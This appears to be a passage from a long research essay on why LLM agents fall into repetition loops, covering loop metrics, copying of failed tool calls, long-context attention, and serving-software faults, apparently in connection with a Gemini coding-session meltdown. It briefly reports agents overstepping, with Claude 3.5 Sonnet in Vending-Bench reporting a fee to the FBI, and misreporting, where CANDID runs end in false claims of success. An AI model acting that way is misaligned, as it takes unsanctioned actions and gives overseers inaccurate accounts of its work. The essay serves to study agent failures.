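An *action loop* is an agent's repetition of a tool call or step that brings no new information. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, turned this into a rule that a program can check. They describe step t of a run by the pair

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t)

where a_t is the tool call, o_t is the result it returned, and κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. The step is a *looping action* if the same pair has already occurred in the run. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. The *loop rate* is the percentage of runs with at least one looping action, so a single wasted call is enough.

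Most of the experiments used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned that same position. The agent repeated the search twice and got the same answer each time because it had not marked the server as visited. It later marked the server and continued the task.

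The rule has two limitations. If an agent edits its code, reruns a test and gets exactly the same error, the rule counts a looping action, even though the agent has learned that the edit didn't help. Some of Gemini's failed repairs might count as looping actions for this reason. The rule also ignores whatever the agent writes between calls. A run full of self-reproach counts the same as one with no comments, so the loop rates don't show how many loops occurred without emotional language.

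The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs under greedy decoding with its full history in context. The loop rate rose to 57.3 percent when Chen and colleagues had the harness summarise the older part of the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. They used a lower threshold for summarising with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks long enough to trigger a summary, its loop rate was 33.1 percent without summaries and 61.9 percent with them.

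To find out why, they reconstructed 300 histories, each ending just before the agent's next action, and made two versions of each, one with the record of the most recent completed call and its result and one without it. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it. Many action loops therefore happen because nothing in the context shows that the agent has already made the call.

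Missing records can't fully explain the loops, though. A quarter of the runs with summaries repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. Summaries designed to list the agent's past actions didn't help much, with loop rates between 52.0 and 62.7 percent.

### When the record makes repetition more likely

In apparent contrast, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small models became more likely to choose a tool call after it had failed. The experiments used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and tool calls that were bound to fail, for example because an argument was missing. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the context contained the call and its error message.

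Adding a failed call to the context does two things. It puts the text of the call where the model can copy it, and it informs the model that the call failed. Gumaan separated them by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. If a is the failed call, C the context before it, and C_neutral and C_fail the contexts after it with each kind of reply, the total change in log-probability is

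log p(a | C_fail) − log p(a | C) = Δ_copy + Δ_meaning

where Δ_copy = log p(a | C_neutral) − log p(a | C), and Δ_meaning is the further change from C_neutral to C_fail. The copying term accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The news of the failure raised the probability slightly more in the tool-calling tasks and lowered it slightly in a second set of tasks, where the models repaired short programs. An explicit instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability about where it was.

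The probability of the call also rose with each identical failure. It was roughly 28 times as high after two failures as after one, and about 56 times as high after three. Xu and colleagues measured the same kind of self-reinforcement with pasted sentences, but here each copy came with a message that it hadn't worked.

Of the agent experiments, this one comes closest to testing the third premise, because the repeated text stays fixed while the context changes from neutral to bad news. The result favours the pure-degeneration account. But a tool's error message is very different from a model calling itself a disgrace, and even the largest of these models is much smaller than Gemini. The copying term was also smaller in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan argues against extrapolating that trend to models of 8 or 70 billion parameters.

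The apparent conflict with *DeLoop* arises mostly because the studies tested different kinds of calls. Gumaan used mistakes that the models were unlikely to make unprompted, so copying could raise their probability a lot. Chen and colleagues tested calls that their model already tended to make. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B chose the call 74 percent of the time when it had not yet run it, and 17 percent of the time when the context showed that it had.

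In both studies, repetition increased when the record of earlier failures was removed. Gumaan let a model with half a billion parameters work freely under greedy decoding. Normally, 31 percent of its failed actions were exact copies of an earlier failed action. When the harness deleted each failed call from the history to give the model a fresh start, the figure rose to 80 percent. Deleting the failure restored the context that had produced it, so greedy decoding made the same choice again.

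### Blocking a call and training against it

Chen and colleagues tried a simple blocker, which stopped repeated calls from running and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already run in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without the blocker. Few repeated calls ran with the blocker, but the agent used almost as many steps as before and solved about the same share of tasks, 25.3 percent compared with 25.1 percent without it.

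Gumaan went further and blocked the model from writing a failed call again during decoding. Exact repeats fell from 31 to 8 percent of failed actions, and the share of runs ending in a loop fell from 29 to 12 percent. The model solved 42 percent of the tasks either way. In both experiments, the repetition was largely a sign that the agent had no other approach to try, and suppressing it did not help the agent find one.

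Training had a deeper effect. For each looping action, Chen and colleagues found the next call in the same run that differed from it and was not itself a repeat. They used direct preference optimisation to make this call more probable than the looping one in the same context. The examples all came from the agent's own runs, and nobody had to label them. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1 percent of runs, down from 57.3 percent, and proposed a repeat in only 13.6 percent of tasks.

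The result depended on which calls were paired. Replacing the preferred call with a random action from the same history lowered the loop rate only to 41.9 percent. In a separate control, both calls were picked at random from later in a run. After about the same amount of training, the model looped slightly more than it had before training.

The trained model seems to have learned mainly to submit an answer and end the run. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the share of next actions that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6 to 24.0 percent, while the share that matched the original agent's eventual recovery hardly changed. Average run length fell from 15 steps to fewer than 5. The success rate stayed nearly the same, at 25.9 percent, which suggests that this model would have failed most of these tasks with or without the loops. For the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the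 same method raised success by about 7 percentage points, so some of their loops probably prevented a solution.

Chen and colleagues removed most action loops with training that didn't consider tone, which is good evidence that these loops don't depend on emotional language. They did not test whether the same training would reduce self-reproachful language after a failure.

### Repeated plans and "I am giving up"

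Agents can also repeat their reasoning while their actions change. A network of government AI institutes measured both kinds of repetition on hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two models, called E and F. It defines *repetitive action* as the same tool call with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns. Model E did this in 28.9 percent of its attempts and Model F in 12.4 percent.

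*Stagnant reasoning* meant that two consecutive pieces of reasoning had a Jaccard similarity above 75 percent. For two sets of words A and B, this is usually

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. "I am a disgrace to my profession" and "I am a disgrace to my family" share six of eight words and score exactly 75 percent, so even Gemini's list of disgraces would sit on the borderline. Model E's reasoning stagnated in 55.3 percent of attempts, compared with 3.6 percent for Model F. At least a quarter of Model E's attempts must therefore have contained stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E repeats its actions because it repeats its thoughts, but they only counted the two and did not intervene on either.

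Their example of stagnant reasoning makes it harder to separate neutral loops from emotional ones. At turn 71 the agent wrote "I am giving up", explained that the system was not responding to tool calls, and tried to call the tool for abandoning the task. The run continued, and the agent wrote the same thing at turn 72. This reads like an accurate report from an agent that couldn't find a way to quit, whereas Gemini's "I give up" in the file-merging session read like despair. A search for expressions of despair would probably flag both.

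Being able to quit may itself reduce looping. Under the standard prompt, Model F abandoned about 40 percent of the runs it failed, and Model E abandoned fewer than 10 percent. Model E, which looped more, often continued until it reached its token limit, and doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. Two models are too few to establish a connection between quitting and looping, but an agent that stops early has less time to repeat itself.

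### Repetition in failed runs

Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them. Chen and colleagues found this in all six models they compared, each working with summaries of its history:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
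| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

The gap is not a reliable measure of how much harm looping does. A hard task can cause both the loop and the failure, and a failing run often lasts longer, which gives it more chances to repeat a call. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which compares 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks, notes that earlier studies of one to three agents could not control for task difficulty.

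Studies of agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard suggest that agents loop mostly because they are stuck. *ComponentBench* (2026) found that 55.8 percent of failed runs ended in a repeated action. The share ranged from roughly 48 to 67 percent depending on the underlying problem, such as finding the right slider but being unable to set it to the right value. In *BrowserForge* (2026), the agent clicked the same spot at least four times on an unchanging page in 29 percent of runs. Giving an agent more steps or a longer history doesn't necessarily help. *CANDID* (2026) reports that doing so mainly caused some runs that would have run out of steps to end in false claims of success instead.

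Looping doesn't always end in failure. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, but still completed 14 of the 44. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro revisited a page in 13 percent of the easy tasks and recovered from 62 percent of those loops. On the hardest tasks, most models repeatedly returned to the same pages.

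A strong model's measured loop rate depends heavily on how loops are defined. *TIDE* (2026) counts only actions in which an agent leaves a state, returns to it, and immediately repeats the same cycle. By this measure, loops made up at most 0.2 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions in any of five environments, but up to 63 percent of one small Mistral model's. Under Chen and colleagues' broader rule, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had a loop rate of 21.3 percent across all tasks without summaries. Occasional wasted calls are apparently common even in strong models, but sustained cycles like the one at the end of the 2025 log are rare, at least in short, well-defined tasks.

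A model can also continue a loop after it has identified the problem. *MacAgentBench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 clicking the same place in a sidebar more than ten times. The model recognised that the clicks weren't working but could not come up with an alternative. Gemini behaved similarly in the compiler session, where it kept acknowledging failure and trying again.

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled each step of 120 runs by three agents. All three agents repeated actions more often in failed runs than in successful ones. In RepairAgent, an older program-repair agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, repeats made up 11.3 percent of consecutive pairs of actions in failed runs and 5.3 percent in successful ones. The sample included only about ten successful runs per agent, and Bouzenia and Pradel do not claim that repetition caused the failures.

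RepairAgent's comments also became repetitive, and it often wrote some version of "The previous fix failed, I need to suggest a new one." It was doing the same kind of work as Gemini, and its context was also filling up with failed fixes, but it repeated a dry status report. A long record of failed repairs is evidently not enough to make a model call itself a disgrace, as Gemini did.

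## Long contexts and thinly spread attention

An agent that has recorded dozens of failed repairs has a long context. If this length caused loops, that would fit the pure-degeneration account, because a context can be long whatever its tone. The usual explanation of how length does harm is *attention dilution*. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the share any single token receives tends to shrink as the context grows, and the model may lose track of the task.

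### How 86 copies outweigh one instruction

Suppose an attention head scores one relevant token 8 points higher than all the others. Heads turn scores into weights with the same exponential formula that turns token scores into probabilities. If there are m copies of the relevant token among N tokens in total, their combined share of the attention is

a = m e^8 / (m e^8 + N − m)

If a relevant token scores 8 points higher than each of the others, it gets e^8, or about 2,981, times as much attention as each of them. That is 75 percent of the attention among 1,000 tokens, but only 3 percent among 100,000. With 86 copies of the token among 100,000, the copies get 72 percent between them. Each copy gets less than 1 percent, but if the same word follows every copy, they all make that word more likely to come next. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a single token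 needs a lead of about ln N to keep half of the attention among N tokens, which is 6.9 points for 1,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000.

The formula also shows that competing tokens can reduce a useful token's share of attention more than a longer context does. In a context of 1,000 tokens, one useful token gets 75 percent of the attention if the rest are irrelevant. If 86 of the others are copies of something else that scores just as high, its share drops to about 1 percent, which is lower than it would be among 100,000 irrelevant tokens.

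This toy calculation leaves out a lot. Irrelevant tokens don't all get the same score, and the more of them there are, the more likely one is to score highly by chance. Many heads also give a large share of their attention to the first token whether or not it is relevant, which is called an *attention sink*. In an example from *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the first of 160 tokens gets about half the attention, roughly eighty times an even share.

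The lead of 8 can also change. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a remedy that multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to log N, which widens the lead as the text gets longer. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different attention heads need different factors.

More importantly, the 86 copies have to exist before they can attract any attention. Xu and colleagues found in their LoopGuard experiments that some heads lock onto the repeated text once a loop is running, so attention is no longer thinly spread. Dilution could therefore help a loop start by weakening the influence of the original task, but it doesn't describe the loop itself.

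### Pokémon and a vending machine

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), contains the best-known observation linking long contexts to repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue* through a harness built by an independent developer, Joel Zhang, and finished its first run after 813 hours. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

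Google calls this observation anecdotal and gives no counts. The long context also contained a large record of earlier play, so the agent had more to copy as well as more to read. The harness included a route-finding tool, a separately prompted copy of Gemini. This tool often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and still found routes of up to 50 moves, so a context of that size evidently didn't prevent the model from planning.

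Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, found no clear link between agents' breakdowns and a full context window. They had nine models run a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages. Trouble usually began when an agent assumed an order had arrived before it had, and then failed to restock the machine. After one such mistake, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Gemini 2.0 Flash, believing its business had failed, begged to be saved from "existential dread". It later worked out the goods had arrived and made some sales.

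The agents saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after this window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered without its context getting shorter. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

That correlation is fragile because it compares nine averages and one model strongly affects it. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days on average but took 111 to fill its window. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. This higher figure may also be misleading, because a model that writes less per simulated day takes more days both to fill its window and to reach the message limit.

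*Vending-Bench* is better evidence that breakdowns don't require a very long context. In experiments discussed later, models' expressions of distress rose over eight short turns. But the benchmark can't rule out an effect of length, since it didn't test contexts above 100,000 tokens, where Google saw repetition. In a smaller comparison using GPT-4o mini, agents with larger context windows did worse.

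### The same task in a longer context

A fairer test keeps the task the same and changes only the surrounding text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) asked five small models to retrieve a four-digit code from a context. With neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right at least 96 percent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the one containing the code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item.

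Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement received in each of about 126,000 trials. Depending on the model, this measure explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much performance suffered, while length explained at most 8 percent. The Qwen model performed well until the correct statement's share of attention fell to about 35 percent, then got much worse. Liu didn't manipulate attention directly, so the result is only a correlation. Still, a log like Gemini's, with many versions of the same code and many similar test results, is probably closer to Liu's competing statements than to neutral filler.

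Length may still matter for reasoning. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports substantial losses on mathematics, question answering and coding, even when the added text was whitespace or the researchers hid it from the model's attention. Liu reproduced the loss with hidden text, but argues that hiding text creates gaps between positions that do not occur in training. The same filler did no harm in the retrieval task when it was visible, but about 4,000 tokens of visible whitespace lowered the Qwen model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 59 to 36 percent.

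These experiments measured accuracy, not repetition. *Copy Less, Ground More* is more relevant to repetition because it measured how much models copied from the prompt while solving arithmetic problems of 10 to 20 steps. When the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the copied share of the reasoning rose from 42 to 71 percent in Qwen-3.5-Plus and by about 10 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.5. This fits Google's observation that a longer history encourages reuse, although copying from a prompt is not the same as looping.

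*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on loops themselves. Agents completed half of a web task, received records of unrelated tasks, and were then asked to complete the other half. GPT-4.1's success rate was 44 percent without the inserted records and 3 percent at 150,000 tokens. Across all lengths, 44 percent of GPT-4.1's runs and 17 percent of Claude 3.7's ended in a loop, but the mix of errors showed no clear trend with length. Agents also often continued the last unrelated task, so the added text distracted them as well as lengthening the context.

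Current models don't necessarily start looping when their history gets very long. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same coding tasks either in fresh sessions or up to 40 in a row. With a million-token window, success rates were lower in long sessions than in fresh ones, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. All three did better with a 200,000-token window and summaries of older history. The agents did less work in long sessions, inspecting fewer files, starting to edit sooner and writing fewer tokens. In a separate set of assistant tasks, this drop in effort began with the second task, long before the window was full.

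*EdgeBench* (2026), by contrast, found that a larger context window helped. Claude Opus 4.8 did better with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one throughout 12-hour runs, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 by the end. This may be because the history of a long task is more useful than the history of other tasks.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine mostly older models identical sequences of operations, with either the full history or a shortened one. Success fell faster with the shortened history as the number of steps grew, and Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps, not the length of the context. *ProgramDistill* (2026) likewise reports that tasks requiring more repairs stayed harder at similar context lengths. But Mittal's comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because a shortened history also leaves out information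 the model may need.

### Separating four causes

A coding session that goes badly lengthens the context while adding recorded failures and more of the model's own text. If the session outgrows the window, the harness may also add *lossy summaries*, which leave out some of the history. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found loops in 22 percent of GPT-5.5's runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70 percent on tasks of eleven or more steps. Any of these four changes to the context might explain the increase, as might the difficulty of the longer tasks.

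The best evidence about recorded failures comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced the earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, the models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. The largest models were almost perfect after an error-free history of the same length, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

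*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the context led 11 models towards structurally similar errors and lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent. Telling a model that an attempt was wrong did not eliminate the effect.

Some of that influence may come from the model's own wording. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing a model's earlier replies often made little difference, and partly restored its performance on mathematics problems spread over several turns. But removing replies also shortens the context, which may explain some of the improvement. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also objects that such studies usually treat the history as a whole, so they don't show which replies matter.

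Gumaan separated the effect of the wording from that of the failure more cleanly by replacing the text of a failed tool call with the harness's description of what went wrong. In the small models tested, this removed 76 percent of the increase in the call's log-probability, even though the context still recorded the failure.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested summaries by restoring an agent to the same saved state at 590 points and letting it continue from either the full recent history or a summary. With the summary, the agent was more likely to fetch information it had already obtained. This helps explain why summaries raised the loop rates that Chen and colleagues measured. But a summary is also shorter than the text it replaces, so the comparison changes the context's length as well as its content.

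Researchers could separate the four causes in a case like the compiler session by extending the restart test proposed earlier. Before each run, they would change the log in one of the following ways and then let the model continue.

| What to vary | Change to the log | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Insert different amounts of neutral, unrelated text | Test results, the model's comments, no summaries |
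| Failures recorded | Change some earlier results from "failed" to "passed", using comments that fit either result | Length, amount of the model's own text, no summaries |
| The model's own text | Replace some comments with equally long neutral text from another source | Length, test results, no summaries |
| Lossy summaries | Leave details of earlier steps out of the log and fill the gap with neutral text | Length, number of failures stated, amount of the model's own text |

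Every version would need to contain the same bug to fix. Researchers would also need to count identical sentences, repeated tool calls and self-reproach separately, since a change could affect one without affecting the others. If neutral text alone made loops more common, that would support the first premise, that loops begin for reasons unrelated to emotion. If recorded failures had an effect at a fixed length, the result would be harder to interpret, because a failed test could prompt both another attempt and self-reproach.

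Even the length of the original Gemini session is uncertain. The press reports give the number of failed attempts and repeated lines, but not the number of tokens in the model's context when it began to repeat itself.

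## Faults in the serving software

The explanations so far assume that Google's servers were running Gemini correctly. A model produces text through *serving software*, which formats the conversation, runs the network for many users at once, picks the tokens and decides when a reply is over. A mistake in any of these steps can make a sound model write nonsense or repeat itself. Kilpatrick's "infinite looping bug" could refer to such a mistake. If so, the first premise of the pure-degeneration account would be literally true, because a broken server affects cheerful and gloomy text alike.

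*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 929 bugs from five widely used serving programs. More than 35 percent did not cause a crash. Of the 102 that produced wrong tokens, 13 caused repetition and 15 caused replies of abnormal length, some of which never stopped.

### How a sound model can produce bad text

The simplest mistakes are in formatting. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark the start and end of each turn, a format called a *chat template*. If the serving software uses the wrong template, the model receives input in a format it has rarely seen. If the software doesn't recognise the token that ends a turn, it makes the model keep generating text after its turn has ended, which the model can easily do by repeating itself.

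The calculations can also go wrong. In February 2024, ChatGPT began giving answers that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to low-level programs that gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips.

Another weak point is the *KV cache*, where a server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. Servers divide this memory into blocks and reuse them between requests. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in which the server stored the results for a prompt beginning "It is", then mistakenly marked the block as free. A second request overwrote it with the results for "I see". When a third request began with "It is", the model read the second request's data, even though the third prompt was correct. Cheong and colleagues reproduced 29 known cache bugs in two popular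 serving programs and found eight new ones, all of which can corrupt the output without causing a crash.

Fluent output doesn't show that a cache is intact. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that single-bit changes to the cached numbers of Qwen3-8B, at 13 of the 16 bit positions, left the text coherent but different from the original.

A server can even cause trouble while doing what a developer asked. Developers who need machine-readable output can enforce a *schema*, a fixed format usually written in JSON. At each step the software removes every token that would break the format and rescales the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token i is

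p′_i = p_i / Σ_{j∈A} p_j

Suppose the model gives 97 percent to a token that would end the reply, but the schema forbids ending there. If "end" had 2 percent and all other permitted tokens shared 1 percent, "end" now has 67 percent. The model writes it, still can't finish, and faces much the same choice again, with self-reinforcement now favouring the same answer. (These numbers are invented.)

### Users' reports about Gemini 3

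In the forum thread *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a user reports replies of "end.end.end" that continued until the tokens ran out, and blames an enforced schema. The loops stopped after the user moved the format into the prompt, but the user also began guiding the model's reasoning, so the fix doesn't show that the schema was the cause. Others in the thread had loops in ordinary coding sessions. One of them, whose problems had started the day before, suspected a configuration change or failing hardware. Google's staff first suggested that the agent was trying too hard to fix an error, then passed the reports to an internal team.

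In *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, another developer reports that about 30 percent of requests for long JSON output failed. In the published reasoning, the model calls the JSON flawless, then checks it again in slightly different words, at one point "for the umpteenth time". It also mentions contradictory requirements in the prompt, so a prompt that the model can't fully satisfy would explain the loop at least as well as a blocked token.

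*Gemini 3 Flash Preview* reports loops in 3 to 5 percent of requests when more than 100 were sent at once, and suggests heavy traffic as the cause. In the post's example, the model tested one number after another, found each correct, and used 15,356 reasoning tokens. But the author also saw loops in batch mode and had set the temperature to 0, which Google warns against for Gemini 3. The post gives no loop rate for the same prompts sent one at a time. A Google employee could not reproduce the loop, but had not yet received the exact prompt.

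### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A company with access to its own servers can do much better than this. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models started complaining about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context window that Anthropic had not yet released. The error affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change increased the share. It peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

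Google said its bug affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic, but the share of users affected could have been much larger. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests at random, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30 percent chance of encountering it. A coding agent can easily send that many in one session.

The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests it affected.

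The third fault was in the code that picks tokens. Anthropic's models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips moved some operations to a more precise 32-bit format. The probabilities 0.4010 and 0.4000 are different in 32 bits, but both round to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. Operations that should have given the same result for the most probable token could therefore give different ones, and sometimes that token was excluded from consideration.

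Anthropic had found this problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed another error. A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and *batch sizes* (the number of requests processed together). The error came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but again did not say what share of requests it affected.

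Anthropic's evaluations missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and the test results were noisy. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked like random variation.

Anthropic does not list repetition among the symptoms. The third fault might have ended some loops, because deep inside a loop the most probable token is the one that continues it. But Lee and colleagues prevented most loops under sampling by changing two tokens at the point where the loop began, which suggests that an unexpected token could also start one. Once the context contains a few copies, even a server without faults will keep producing more.

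### Repetition in two cases from 2026

The closest parallel to a "looping bug" comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's account, says that users of Zhipu's GLM-5 models reported garbled text, rare characters and repetition in complex coding tasks. Zhipu's engineers could not reproduce these problems in a standard set-up. When they imitated live traffic and raised the load, the problems appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

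They traced the main problem to the KV cache. One part of the system could reclaim a block for a new request while another part was still writing to it. A second fault let the model read cached data before the data had finished loading. Fixing the first fault reportedly cut the rate of anomalies from over 0.001 percent to below 0.0003 percent. The starting rate is far below the 0.03 to 0.05 percent seen in the simulation. The two figures may describe different conditions, or one may be wrong in the summary.

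Zhipu also found a way to monitor the output with little extra computation. In *speculative decoding*, a faster process drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Acceptance rates were very low when text was garbled and very high when it was repetitive, so the company's software now aborts a reply when the main model accepts more than 96 percent of the drafted tokens. Any loop is easy to draft, whatever started it, so high acceptance isn't evidence of a server fault. The improvement after the cache repair is better evidence of one, although the summary doesn't separate repetition from garbled text.

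A caching fault in Claude Code caused repetition in a different way. In March 2026 Anthropic changed the software to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug caused the software to clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool calls. The fault was in the harness rather than the servers running the model. This behavior is consistent with experiments in which Chen and colleagues deleted the record of an agent's last call and the agent made the call again.

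### Tests that separate the server from the model

The most direct test is to replay the same request with the same weights and settings on other hardware. Anthropic's faulty search gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which showed that the error was in the TPU code. When episodes are rare, a few clean replays prove little, because a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one episode if the true rate is 1 percent, and about 7,500 if it is 4 in 10,000, as in Zhipu's simulation.

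If the full log is available, a tester can also run it through a correctly working copy of the model and check the probability of each token. Probabilities near zero would suggest a fault. For a loop, only the text before the repetition is informative, because any correctly working model will assign a high probability to the fortieth repetition of a sentence.

Serving faults also tend to start on a particular date or vary with traffic. A loop rate that jumps after a software update, with the model unchanged, points to the server. To test for load, researchers can borrow the design of *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), which ran each prompt ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered a cache bug. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much a normal concurrent request changes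 the answer, so the further change in the third could be attributed to the bug.

Open weights let outsiders run a model on serving software of their choice. Anyone with enough hardware can do this with GLM-5, though the model has 744 billion parameters, according to its model page, *GLM-5*. If the behaviour appears in several independent programs, a fault in the original server is unlikely to be the cause. Retraining gives similar evidence. *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev* reports that reinforcement learning reduced a coding model's continuous repetition within a turn from 0.34 percent to zero. Because training changes the weights, the repetition probably came from the model rather than the serving software.

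The most relevant test for meltdowns is whether failure at the task predicts the episode. A cache bug doesn't depend on whether the compiler's tests passed, so if episodes are much more common after failures, under the same load, the model is probably responding to the failure. But sessions with many failures also contain more requests. If a fault affects 0.1 percent of requests, a session of 10 requests has a 1 percent chance of an episode and a session of 100 has almost a 10 percent chance. Researchers would therefore need to compare rates per request. They would also need to check that the server wasn't causing the failures, as Anthropic's did when it put syntax errors into code.

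### Applying the tests to Gemini

| Test | Result that would suggest a serving fault | Can outsiders run it on Gemini? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on other hardware | Episodes disappear on a healthy server | No |
| Time and load | The rate changes with updates or traffic | Only in part |
| Open weights | Independent software doesn't reproduce the episodes | No |
| Task failure | The rate per request is the same after success and failure | Yes, on models Google still offers |

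Google has not released Gemini's weights, so nobody outside the company can run two of the tests. Outsiders can record how often their own requests loop at different hours, but they can't see the total load, which batch a request was in, or when the servers were updated. They could give a current Gemini model solvable and impossible tasks at the same times and compare the results. That would not settle what happened in 2025, because the version and settings used in the Cursor session are unknown.

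The limited public evidence suggests that the model, rather than the serving software, was the source of at least the self-reproach. The compiler log stayed coherent and grew bleaker over more than 20 attempts. An agent normally sends a new request after each tool result, so a temporary fault would have had to affect the same session repeatedly, and in the same direction each time. A misrouted session could have stayed on a bad server, as happened at Anthropic, but none of the faults described above turned competent text into steadily darker comments about the work. Researchers have also reproduced expressions of distress in Google's Gemma, which they can run on their own machines.

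A fault in the serving software could, however, explain the 86 identical lines. They could have come from a single reply, and one corrupted block or one missed stop token might have been enough to start them or keep them going. Such a fault would account for the loop at the end of the session, but the earlier comments would still be attributable to the model. Google could narrow down the cause considerably by disclosing whether its 2025 updates changed the model or the software that serves it.

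## Escalation and stationary cycling as a test

If the 86 identical lines and the comments before them had different causes, the pattern of the text may help to distinguish those causes. An ordinary repetition loop should settle into a *stationary cycle*, in which content and intensity stay the same from round to round and entropy is close to zero. If the meaning of each despairing sentence helps to produce the next, the text should instead show *escalation*, with each round more intense or sweeping than the last and the wording still changing.

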